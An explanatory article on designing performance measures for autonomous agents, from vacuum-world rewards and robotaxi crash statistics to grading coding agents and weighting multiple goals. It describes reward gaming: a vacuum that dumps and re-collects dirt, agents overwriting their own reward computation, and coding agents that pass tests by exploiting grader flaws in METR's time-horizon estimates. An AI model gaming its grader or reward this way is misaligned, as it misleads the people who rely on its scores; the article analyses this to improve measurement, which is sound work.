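# Choosing performance measures for autonomous agents

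## What a performance measure is

A performance measure is the standard by which people judge how well an autonomous agent has done. Robot vacuum cleaners, self-driving taxis, and programs that rank a news feed or write software all act without step-by-step instruction. Somebody has to decide what a good job is before anyone can tell whether one version of an agent is better than another. An agent that learns or plans will search for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour its designer never considered, so a flaw in the measure tends to make the agent behave badly.

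### Agents, trajectories and policies

*Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), a chapter of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, such as wheels or a suction motor. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a new state follows. The full sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory, written τ. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, written π. One policy can produce many trajectories, because the starting state varies and chance affects what happens during a run.

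The measure works on two levels, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out with two functions. G(τ) is a number that scores a single trajectory. J(π) scores a policy, and it is the expected value of G over the trajectories that the policy produces:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

Because J cannot be observed directly, people estimate it by running the agent many times, scoring each run with G and taking the mean. If J(π₁) is greater than J(π₂), π₁ is the better policy by that measure. A different G may reverse the order, and a learning algorithm would then end up with a different policy. Economists call G utility, reinforcement learning researchers call it return, and control engineers call it cost, which they minimise.

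A story in Russell and Norvig shows why the second level is necessary. A man sees a friend across an empty Paris street and starts to cross, and a cargo door that fell off an airliner at 33,000 feet crushes him. G is at its worst on that trajectory. Yet crossing when there is no traffic is a good policy, because it nearly always ends well and he could not have foreseen the door. Designers could not build an agent whose every action turned out best in hindsight without knowing the future.

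### The standard, the reward and the reported metric

Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum wants a clean floor. The engineers train the robot on a signal of one point for each piece of dirt it picks up, and the brochure lists how many square metres it covers on one charge. The cleanliness of the floor, the points and the area covered might each be described as "how well the robot does", but any one of them can change without the others changing.

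Strictly speaking, the performance measure is what the agent's owner wants. Machines have no desires of their own, according to the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, so the measure exists at first only in the mind of the designer or the users, who may have trouble writing it down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the designer's real preferences over outcomes, r*, from the approximation that the agent optimises instead, r̂.

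The engineers' signal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step based on the state, the action and the next state. In the simplest case, the return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. If the rewards add up to G, training directly optimises the performance measure. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, state as a hypothesis that every goal can be thought of as maximising such an expected sum. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) spells out what this would mean when a designer has the goal and a separate agent does the learning. There must be a reward function under which the designer prefers one policy to another exactly when, from some step onwards, the preferred policy's expected running total stays higher.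 The designer may also observe more than the agent does, as when an owner sees crumbs under the sofa that the robot's sensor misses.

Even a designer who can write down the performance measure may have reason to train the agent on a different reward. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reviews and extends work on optimal reward design, which starts from the fact that real agents have limits, for instance in the range of policies they can represent. Such an agent can score higher on the designer's measure after training on a different reward than after training on the measure itself. A mismatch between reward and measure is therefore a mistake only when people forget that the two differ.

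That is most likely to happen with the metric people report after training, such as the number in the brochure. If a team adds hints to the reward for training and then reports the total of that reward, the total can rise while the floor gets no cleaner. Knox and colleagues recommend that designers write the true reward and any added hints as separate functions, report both totals, and use the true reward as the main evaluation metric where possible.

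### Why outsiders set the standard

Russell and Norvig argue that outside observers should set and apply the standard for an agent's success, because some agents could not evaluate themselves and others would delude themselves. People also delude themselves when they fail to get something and decide they never wanted it, as in the fable of the sour grapes. The third edition of *Intelligent Agents* adds that the measure should score states of the environment, not states of the agent. If success depended on the agent's own rating, the agent could reach perfection by changing that rating.

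In a learning system, this is a practical matter of where the score is computed. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, so even a robot's own motors fall outside the agent. The reward computation is deliberately placed outside too, because it defines the task. If the agent could overwrite that computation, its best available move would be to do so.

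A designer can put a copy of the performance measure inside the agent, even though the measure itself is an outside standard. The textbook calls this copy a utility function, and an agent that maximises it does well by the external measure as long as the two agree. Other agents have no copy, such as the textbook's simplest vacuum cleaner, which follows one rule (if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square). Nothing in its program represents a clean floor.

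### Measure outcomes, not behaviour

A standard set outside the agent can still be a bad one. In their textbook, Russell and Norvig first propose scoring a vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, but they point out in a footnote that a clever agent could score well by bringing in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleaning it up. In the third edition, the agent dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and cleans it up again. The amount of dirt collected measures how much cleaning the agent does, but the owner wants a clean floor. Russell and Norvig advise designing the measure around what one wants in the environment, not around how one thinks the agent should behave.

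The rule exists because a designer who rewards a behaviour relies on it to produce the wanted result in every situation the agent will meet. Sutton and Barto describe a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and might find ways to capture them but still lose the game. They would reward the program only for winning.

Researchers on self-driving cars have often rewarded behaviour as well as outcomes. In a 2021 survey, Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of 19 publications applying reinforcement learning to driving did so. The designers gave points for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight, or took points away for changing lanes. A penalty on lane changes discourages a car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Knox and colleagues also found no research on how to measure how well a scoring function fits the interests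 of the people it affects. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) has since proposed one such method, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how far a reward function preserves human preferences.

The designers added hints along the way because outcomes arrive late. Much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car reached its destination, and after an hour on the road it is hard to tell which of thousands of actions deserves the credit. Hints speed up learning, but they can also lower the best performance the agent will ever reach, and a designer pleased with the faster progress may not notice. Some methods of adding hints are proven to leave the best policies unchanged, and Knox and colleagues advise designers to draw on those.

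Outcomes can also be harder to measure. According to the 1995 footnote, judging how clean a floor is takes more work than weighing the dirt.

### A worked example: the agent that dumps dirt

The smallest vacuum world in the textbook has two squares, A and B, and runs for 1,000 steps. The agent can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. To make the cheat possible, this example adds a fifth action, Dump, which empties the agent's bag onto its square. Each square starts with one piece of dirt, and the agent starts on A. Suck picks up all the dirt on the agent's square. The performance measure is based on the number of clean squares after each action.

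The honest cleaner follows the textbook's simple rule. It sucks on step 1, moves to B on step 2, sucks on step 3, and then shuttles between two clean squares for the remaining 997 steps. It collects two pieces of dirt. At one point per clean square per step, it earns one point for each of the first two steps and two points for each of the other 998, for a total of 2 + 1,996 = 1,998 points.

A crude dumper never leaves A. It sucks on odd steps and dumps on even ones, so it collects the same piece of dirt 500 times. A is clean half the time and B is never clean, which earns 500 points. A more thorough dumper copies the honest cleaner for three steps, then stays on B, where it repeatedly dumps both pieces and sucks them up again until time runs out. It does this 498 times, so it collects 998 pieces, including the first two.

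| Agent | Pieces of dirt collected | Points for clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Honest cleaner | 2 | 1,998 |
| Dumper that stays on A | 500 | 500 |
| Dumper that first cleans both squares | 998 | 1,499 |

The honest cleaner scores lowest on dirt collected, by a factor of 250 or more, but highest on clean squares, even though the agents behave the same way in both columns. The thorough dumper still gets three quarters of the honest cleaner's points in the second column, because A stays clean throughout and B is clean every other step. An agent that maximises its score will still avoid cheating under the better measure, because honest cleaning scores higher.

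A designer could instead patch the first measure by subtracting every piece the agent dumps. The agent that only cleans would then score 2, and the two that dump dirt would score 0. But the patch covers only the trick the designer thought of. An agent could still gain points by knocking over a flowerpot and vacuuming up the soil. Under the clean-floor count, it would lose points for as long as the soil lay there.

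These figures are values of G, each for a single trajectory. J is the average of G when all four patterns of clean and dirty squares are equally likely at the start and the agent always starts on A. The honest cleaner scores 2,000 if both squares start clean, 2,000 if only A is dirty, 1,999 if only B is dirty and 1,998 if both are, so its J is 1,999.25. No policy can beat that when there is no penalty for movement. With a penalty of one point per move, the honest cleaner's 998 moves reduce its score to 1,000 when both squares start dirty, while an agent that cleans both squares and then stands still scores 1,997.

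How much harm a performance measure does depends on what the agent can do. An exercise in the 1995 chapter awards 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up, and subtracts 1 point per action and 1,000 if the agent switches itself off away from home. This is nearly the count the footnote warns about, but it is harmless in the exercise because none of the agent's five actions puts dirt on the floor. If a Dump action were added, the agent would gain 98 points each time it dumped a piece of dirt and sucked it up again. A measure's description can also differ from the code that computes it. *The Vacuum World*, a Lisp version of the exercise, also describes the measure as 100 points per piece vacuumed, but it counts the pieces in the agent's bag at the time of scoring. Under that code, an agent would gain nothing by dumping dirt and picking it up again, though it could still raise its score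 by fetching dirt from outside.

### The automated taxi

The vacuum cleaner has one main goal, but the textbook's other running example, an automated taxi, has many. In both the 1995 edition and the fourth, the taxi's goals are a safe, fast, legal and comfortable trip and maximum profit. More specifically, they include reaching the correct destination, using little fuel, limiting wear on the vehicle and not disturbing other drivers. Russell and Norvig note that some of these goals conflict and that there will be trade-offs, but do not discuss the trade-offs further.

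Speed and safety conflict on a wet road, so if G is to be one number, someone has to decide how many minutes of delay a given reduction in crash risk is worth. Comfort has no obvious unit. Lawfulness is hard to reconcile with the rule about outcomes, because keeping to the speed limit is conduct, yet many people want it from a taxi even on an empty road. Profit depends on the period counted, so a company that counts one evening's fares may prefer a different driver from a company that counts ten years of returning customers.

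The list mostly covers the interests of the passenger and the owner. Knox and colleagues add pedestrians, cyclists, residents, regulators and the public body that maintains the roads, and they expect the weight given to each to vary by region. Even the passenger's wishes are uncertain. The fourth edition notes that a driver usually can't tell whether a new customer prefers a leisurely ride or a quick one, and it suggests that a taxi might learn from tips, which passengers withhold after a rough journey. Tips are easy to count, but they reveal little about the comfort of a passenger who never tips, and they don't measure harm to people outside the taxi, such as a cyclist it forces off the road.

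## What makes a measure objective and measurable

"Objective" has at least three meanings, and a measure can be objective in one sense but not the others. Suppose a taxi company distrusts tips as a guide to comfort. It could survey its passengers or record how sharply the car brakes, and most people would call the braking record more objective.

### Three meanings of "objective"

In one sense, a measure is objective if it does not depend on what the agent reports about itself. Russell and Norvig ask for this independence when they leave the standard to outside observers. For example, a ceiling camera can check whether a floor is clean without relying on the robot vacuum's own message that it is. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives a human example of inaccurate self-reports, in which men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often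 and by a larger amount.

In another sense, a measure is objective if different observers who apply it get the same result. A measure can be independent of the agent without being reproducible in this way, as when two passengers on the same ride give it three stars and five. A measure can also be reproducible but depend on the agent. Everyone who opens the vacuum's log will read the same number, even if the robot's sensor missed the crumbs under the sofa.

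People also call a measure objective when they mean that it contains no value judgements. Some measurements are objective in this sense. The weight of the dust in a vacuum cleaner's bag, for example, does not depend on anyone's values. But the weight becomes a performance measure only when somebody decides that more dust is better. Every performance measure therefore contains at least one value judgement, about which outcomes are better than others.

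When a goal is exact, the value judgement lies outside the measure, and whether the agent achieved the goal is a factual question. In chess, for example, both players accept that checkmate wins. "A clean floor" is less exact, because it leaves open whether one wine stain is worse than a thin film of dust over the whole room. "Safe driving" leaves open how many broken legs are as bad as one death. Anyone who writes a formula to score such goals has to answer these questions, so the formula includes their value judgements.

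The definition of a performance measure rests on values, but the measure isn't therefore arbitrary and can be independent and reproducible. Two people who disagree about whether a minor injury should count as a failure can still agree on how many minor injuries there were, if "minor injury" has a written definition.

### Constructs, reliability and validity

Safety and comfort are what social scientists call constructs, things that researchers cannot observe directly. They infer these from things they can observe, using what Jacobs and Wallach call a measurement model. The model always involves assumptions. Even measuring height requires some, for example about whether shoes count and whether standing height is the right measure for someone who uses a wheelchair.

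The simplest model treats each measurement as the true value plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

Here h is a person's true height, ĥₙ is the nth measurement and εₙ is its error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. If everyone rounds up, the mean settles on a number that is too high, and more measurements won't correct it. Similarly, over a thousand taxi rides the effect of chance potholes averages out, but the error from a sensor that reads 10% low does not.

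Reliability concerns errors that vary between measurements. Jacobs and Wallach concentrate on test–retest reliability, the extent to which repeated measurements agree when the construct has not changed. One of their examples is Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience. He scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a model that estimates teachers' effectiveness from changes in their students' test scores. His teaching can hardly have changed that much. But a score can also change because the construct itself has changed. Adults get shorter as they age, and a self-driving car may drive differently after a software update.

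A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. A highly reliable measure can still be invalid. Some American health systems use models to pick out the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and many of these models use the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Costs are easy to look up, and rerunning a model on the same bills would produce the same list of patients. But Black patients had much lower costs than white patients with the same needs, partly because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

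Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. The table applies each one to a company that uses sharp braking to measure comfort.

| Aspect of validity | Question about the braking record |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible to someone who has taken the rides? |
| Content | Does braking cover all of comfort, including heat, noise and swaying in bends? |
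| Convergent | Do the scores agree with an established measure, such as a well-tested passenger survey? |
| Discriminant | Do the scores mostly track something else, such as how heavy the traffic was? |
| Predictive | Do they predict things outside the measure, such as whether passengers book again? |
| Hypothesis | Do they support what researchers already believe about comfort, such as that jolting rides make people feel ill? |
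| Consequential | What happens once the company uses them? Does the car start to brake too late? |

Agreement between measures can mislead if they share a fault. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend and counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that never led to an arrest and count false arrests as reoffending.

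People sometimes disagree about a measure because they mean different things by a word such as "fair", and better data will not settle that disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people who disagree in this way should debate their values openly, because the people a system affects find it harder to join an argument about mathematics.

### Why ranks cannot be added

How a score can be used also depends on its type of scale. American police record the worst injury in a crash with a letter: K for killed, A for an incapacitating injury, B for a lesser visible injury, C for a possible injury and O for none. This is an ordinal scale, which ranks the outcomes but does not measure the distances between them.

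Suppose an analyst codes the letters from 0 for O to 4 for K and adds up the scores for two taxi fleets that drive the same distance. The northern fleet has one crash, which kills someone, and scores 4. The southern fleet has five crashes with possible injuries and scores 5, so the northern fleet looks safer. If a second analyst codes a death as 10 and leaves the other codes alone, the northern fleet scores 10 and looks twice as dangerous as the southern. Both codings keep the letters in the same order, and the scale gives no reason to prefer either. Analysts therefore have to decide how much worse a death is than a possible injury before they can add the scores.

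In a five-star rating, the step from one star to two need not mean as much as the step from four to five. Counts have equal steps, so the gap between five and ten crashes equals the gap between ten and fifteen, and ten crashes are twice as many as five.

Even with counts, the choice of unit can mislead. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, explains why it reports crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one improvement takes a car from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash, and another takes a car from 250,000 to 500,000. Each adds 250,000 miles per crash, but over 2 million miles the first reduces crashes by a quarter, from about 2.7 to 2, and the second reduces them by half, from 8 to 4.

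### Counting a robotaxi's crashes

Even a simple count involves many decisions, as Waymo's safety figures show. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compiles the figures itself and compares them with estimates for human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
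|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The first decision is what counts as a crash. Companies that operate driverless cars in the United States must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, about even contact that causes minor damage. Human drivers often don't report a scraped bumper to anyone. Comparing all crashes would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are, so Waymo concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. The reduction in airbag crashes is 82% or 95%, depending on which vehicle's airbag has to deploy for the crash to count.

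A crash counts as serious only if Waymo reported a serious or fatal injury to NHTSA and a police report puts someone's injury in category A or K. Waymo requests these police reports from the authorities and marks the crash as "unknown" in this category if the report has not arrived by publication. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and includes injuries to people outside the car. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle or the vehicle was in a legal parking space, because police data on human drivers also exclude such vehicles.

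The category also contains a value judgement. A crash that kills four people counts the same as one that leaves a single person with an incapacitating injury. Waymo has a practical reason for this, since the federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash. It also has a good reason to group deaths with serious injuries, because if it counted serious injuries alone, a car whose crashes always killed people would have a perfect score.

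Evaluators must also decide whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the human rate for crashed vehicles. Using the lower human figure would make robotaxis look nearly twice as bad relative to human drivers.

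The human benchmark also has to account for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises its benchmark for crashes with any injury. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury benchmark of 0.21 and the airbag benchmarks don't include this correction. Some serious human crashes probably go unreported too, in which case the 95% figure understates Waymo's advantage.

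The human benchmark for serious injuries depends heavily on location. It is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.15 in Los Angeles. Waymo leaves out freeways and, within each city, gives more weight to the human crash rates of the areas where its cars drive most. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages. The benchmark is therefore too low if Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, and too high if they do a smaller share.

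Finally, chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference in serious-injury crashes. The published rates imply that Waymo's cars had about 3, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. If such crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's true average is about 0.6 to 8.8. Even at the top of that range, the reduction would be about 85%. With a count this small, however, one "unknown" crash that turned out to be serious would raise Waymo's rate by a third. The interval also doesn't account for errors in the benchmark, such as a mistake in the adjustment for location.

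These figures are largely reproducible. Waymo publishes its mileage, the identification number of each crash and the benchmark data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, and peer-reviewed journals have published the methods. The figures are less independent, because most of the raw data come from Waymo's own reports. NHTSA can investigate inconsistencies in those reports, and police records provide a further check on the most serious cases.

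A 2023 crash in San Francisco shows why independence matters. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The car stopped, then dragged her 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began.

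Two studies of insurance claims, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, come closest to an outside check on Waymo's figures. The larger, covering 25 million miles, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Insurance claims are reported through a different channel from police reports, so the agreement between the two is some evidence of convergent validity. But Swiss Re worked with Waymo on these studies, so they are not fully independent.

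A critic could accept these numbers and still question the comparison. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers because Waymo wants to know how its cars change road safety as it is now. A city that wants robotaxis to match a sober, attentive driver would need a benchmark with a lower crash rate, and nobody has good figures for how many miles such people drive. Waymo separates the claim that its cars crash less than people do from the claim that they are safe enough, and supports the second claim with a separate set of engineering evidence called a safety case.

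Crash counts also leave out harms that involve no crash. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority asked state regulators to refuse Waymo permission to run a citywide commercial service. It cited emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic, some for minutes and some for hours. Waymo's figures include crashes in which another car hits a stopped robotaxi, but not the time a fire engine loses behind one. They also wouldn't include a robotaxi that illegally passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

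### How many miles a rare event takes

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, examines how far self-driving cars must drive without killing anyone to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

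Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile, so that p = 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is this small. To be 95% confident, one wants a fleet as deadly as human drivers to have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death:

e^(−pn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ p = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to complete the test for deaths. Rarer events require longer tests. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same calculation gives a test of 3.9 million miles.

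This is a lower bound, since it assumes no deaths during the test. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the original figure, but the national death rate is a poor standard for the company. The national rate includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison, and motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. The rate also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

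Answering stricter questions takes far more driving. According to Kalra and Paddock, it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. A fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

*Automated Driving System Safety (2020)* objects that estimates of this size use the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the 275 million miles, which were calculated without the bell curve. It also has limited force against the 5 billion, because a fleet that drove that far would have about 43 deaths, and Kalra and Paddock consider the approximation sound above 30. It matters much more when the improvement is large. For a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, their formula gives about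 78 million miles, but driving that far without a single death would not rule out a death rate more than three times the human one.

Designers of safety measures must therefore choose between what matters most and what they can measure soon. Deaths matter most, but a company might release a dozen versions of its software before it had enough data to judge one of them by deaths. Minor injuries accumulate much faster, but a car with few minor crashes could still be prone to rare, severe ones. Waymo's category of serious injury or worse is a compromise. Even for that category, the company usually pools data from every version of its software to get enough miles, so the rate is an average over past versions, and the newest may be better or worse.

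### Why California dropped disengagement reports

Regulators have looked for events that are common enough to count and still related to safety. For years, California relied on disengagements, which occur when the automated system switches off or hands control to a person. Every company that tested self-driving cars had to report annually how many miles its cars had driven and how often they had disengaged.

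Disengagements were easy to count, but the meaning of the count was unclear. A test driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble produces more disengagements than one who waits, even in the same car. A company could therefore improve its figures by telling its drivers to wait longer, which would make testing more dangerous. A company that tested on difficult streets would also look worse than one that tested on an empty road.

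On April 28, 2026, California adopted new rules that ended the disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagements gave the department no meaningful insight into safety, because they included precautionary and routine interventions. The industry had made the same argument and had collectively opposed a proposal to expand the reports. The argument was sound, although the companies' dislike of the measure is not evidence against it.

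The scope of the old rule is somewhat unclear. The DMV describes it as applying to any deactivation of the automated mode. Under the narrower definition in the California State Assembly's paper, a disengagement counted only if the technology failed or safety required a person to take over. Companies may also have interpreted the rule differently, which would mean their totals were not comparable. The reports also covered only cars under a testing permit, which left out commercial services.

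California replaced the single count with several kinds of data:

- **System failures.** Companies report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilisations.** Companies report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it away, in person or remotely. They must say how long it stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.
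- **Hard braking.** Companies report when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
- **Miles driven.** Companies report total mileage, which makes it possible to turn the other counts into rates.

Hard-braking reports apply only to cars under a testing permit, while the other reports also apply to commercial services. The DMV now also requires crash reports under both kinds of permit.

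The report on system failures comes closest to replacing the disengagement count. It is probably the more valid measure, since it excludes takeovers that have nothing to do with a failure, such as when the driver stops for lunch. But it may be less reproducible. Someone at the company, which has an interest in the answer, has to decide whether the driver took over because of a malfunction or out of caution, and two engineers might classify the same event differently.

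The definition of hard braking leaves little to judgement, so any two people with the same sensor data should reach the same count. The count is harder to interpret because it includes both braking for a child, which is right, and braking for a plastic bag, which may cause the driver behind to run into the car. In 2023, NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked inappropriately and that other vehicles had hit them from behind. California asks companies to report what kind of object set off the braking, which should help to separate necessary from unnecessary braking.

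Immobilisation reports fill the gap that San Francisco had complained about. Before the new rules, the DMV learned of stranded cars only from social media and the news. These counts will need interpretation too. In December 2025, a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic lights and many Waymo cars stopped in the road, which revealed a weakness in the software. In 2023, activists stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Both kinds of stop would count as immobilisations.

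### Grading software agents automatically

A program that writes software seems much easier to judge than one that drives a car. The grader can run the code and check whether it works thousands of times a day without anyone getting hurt. The result doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its success.

Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models, work this way. In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, both of which OpenAI audited in 2026, an agent receives a description of a problem in an existing software project and changes the code to solve it. The grader then runs a set of tests. A test may reject a correct solution because it differs from the one the test's author had in mind, or accept a broken solution because the test never checks the broken part. A flawed test usually gives the same wrong result every time, so rerunning it doesn't reveal the fault,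 and somebody has to read the problems, tests and solutions. Even a correct solution may not be code that the project's maintainers would want to use.

For qualities that tests cannot check, such as whether an explanation is clear, developers often use a language model as the judge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable? (2025)* applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these judges. A developer can test reliability by having a judge grade the same answer twice. Validity is harder to test because it depends on the context. A judge that does well on news summaries may do badly on legal ones. Agreement between two judges is weak evidence of validity if both score long answers higher, because they may then agree on the longer answer even when it is worse.

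The scale also matters. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks AI models correctly, without asking whether the distances between scores mean anything. Suppose one model solves 99% of tasks and another solves 99.9%. The gap is less than one percentage point, but the weaker model fails ten times as often.

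Which measure is better depends on its use. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two engineers who work with coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be correct. Her measure cannot rise above 100%, so as all models improve, she will notice less difference between the most expensive models and cheap ones. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with a tolerable error rate. His measure has no upper limit, so he may keep seeing a difference indefinitely. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with an upper limit, the gap between developers who keep spending exponentially more on training and those on a fixed budget eventually shrinks to nothing, as long as both benefit from better hardware and methods, but that on some measures without a limit it never does. A government that wants to know whether advanced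 capabilities will spread widely could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same models, depending on the measure it chooses.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses the kind of measure the second engineer needs. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest.

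The disagreement is about what to measure, so running the tests again would not show which figure to use. Suppose an agent passes the tests by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. If the run counts as a success, the horizon measures how well the agent can satisfy a grader. If it counts as a failure, the horizon measures how much work an employer could hand over and expect to get done, but it may understate what the agent could do if it tried the task honestly. If the run is left out, the estimate rests on the tasks the agent did not cheat on, which may be easier or harder than the rest. Somebody also has to decide which runs involved cheating, and two reviewers may disagree.

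## Combining several goals into one measure

If one taxi is safer and another is faster, a company can measure safety and speed perfectly and still not know which taxi is better.

Suppose the company has three driving policies, each scored from 0 to 10 on safety and on speed. Policy A scores (10, 0), so it is very safe and very slow. Policy B scores (0, 10), and policy C scores (4, 4). For simplicity, each policy gets the same scores on every ride.

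### Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. For example, a policy that is safer than another and just as fast dominates it. A company can discard the dominated policy without deciding how much safety matters relative to speed, as long as more of each is better.

The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other available policy dominates. A, B and C are all on it, so dominance doesn't help the company choose among them. It helps even less when there are many attributes. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) notes that the number of undominated options typically grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

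### Weighted sums

The most common way to choose is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

U = w₁ × safety + w₂ × speed

The designer supplies the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Weighting works well when the attributes have market prices. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a mine yields several minerals, and each mineral's weight is its price per kilo.

No weighting selects C. A scores 10w₁, B scores 10w₂ and C always scores 4. Since the weights add up to 1, at least one is 0.5 or more, so A or B scores at least 5. If C were (6, 6) instead, it would win whenever w₁ was between 0.4 and 0.6. On a chart of safety against speed, (6, 6) lies above the straight line from A to B, and (4, 4) lies below it. Somebody might still reasonably want C. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mine owner who prefers a site with a little of both minerals because it at least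 partly satisfies two clients.

Weights also depend on units, because each weight is the value of one unit of its attribute. Suppose the speed score is in miles per hour above some minimum, and the weights are 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for speed. Policy A scores 6 in total and policy B scores 4, so A wins. If an engineer switches the speed data to kilometres per hour but keeps the same weights, B's speed score rises from 10 to 16.1 and its total rises to 6.4, so B wins. The policies have not changed, but the engineer has unintentionally raised the value of speed by 61%.

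Designers often try to avoid this by rescaling each attribute so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The effect of the weights then depends on which options are available. With the same weights, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. Adding a reckless policy that scores (−10, 10), which B dominates, extends the safety range to −10 to 10, so B's safety of 0 is rescaled to 0.5. B's total rises to 0.7, and B now beats A because of a policy nobody would choose. Saying that safety gets 60% of the weight therefore means little unless the designer also fixes the units or the range.

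It is also hard to predict what a given set of weights will do. The company gets B at every value of w₁ from 0.01 to 0.49, but gets A at 0.51. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers usually pick some weights, train the agent, look at its behaviour and adjust the weights until the behaviour seems acceptable. They see only a few of the possible trade-offs this way, so they may miss a much better one. One research team used a single hand-built reward to control a clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly, and got acceptable results. A later study of the same task tried several utility functions and found better policies.

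### Constraints with thresholds

Instead of weighing safety against speed, the company can set a minimum for safety and choose the fastest policy that meets it:

maximise speed, subject to safety ≥ t

The designer chooses the threshold t and the attribute to maximise. C wins if t is 4, and A wins if t is 5.

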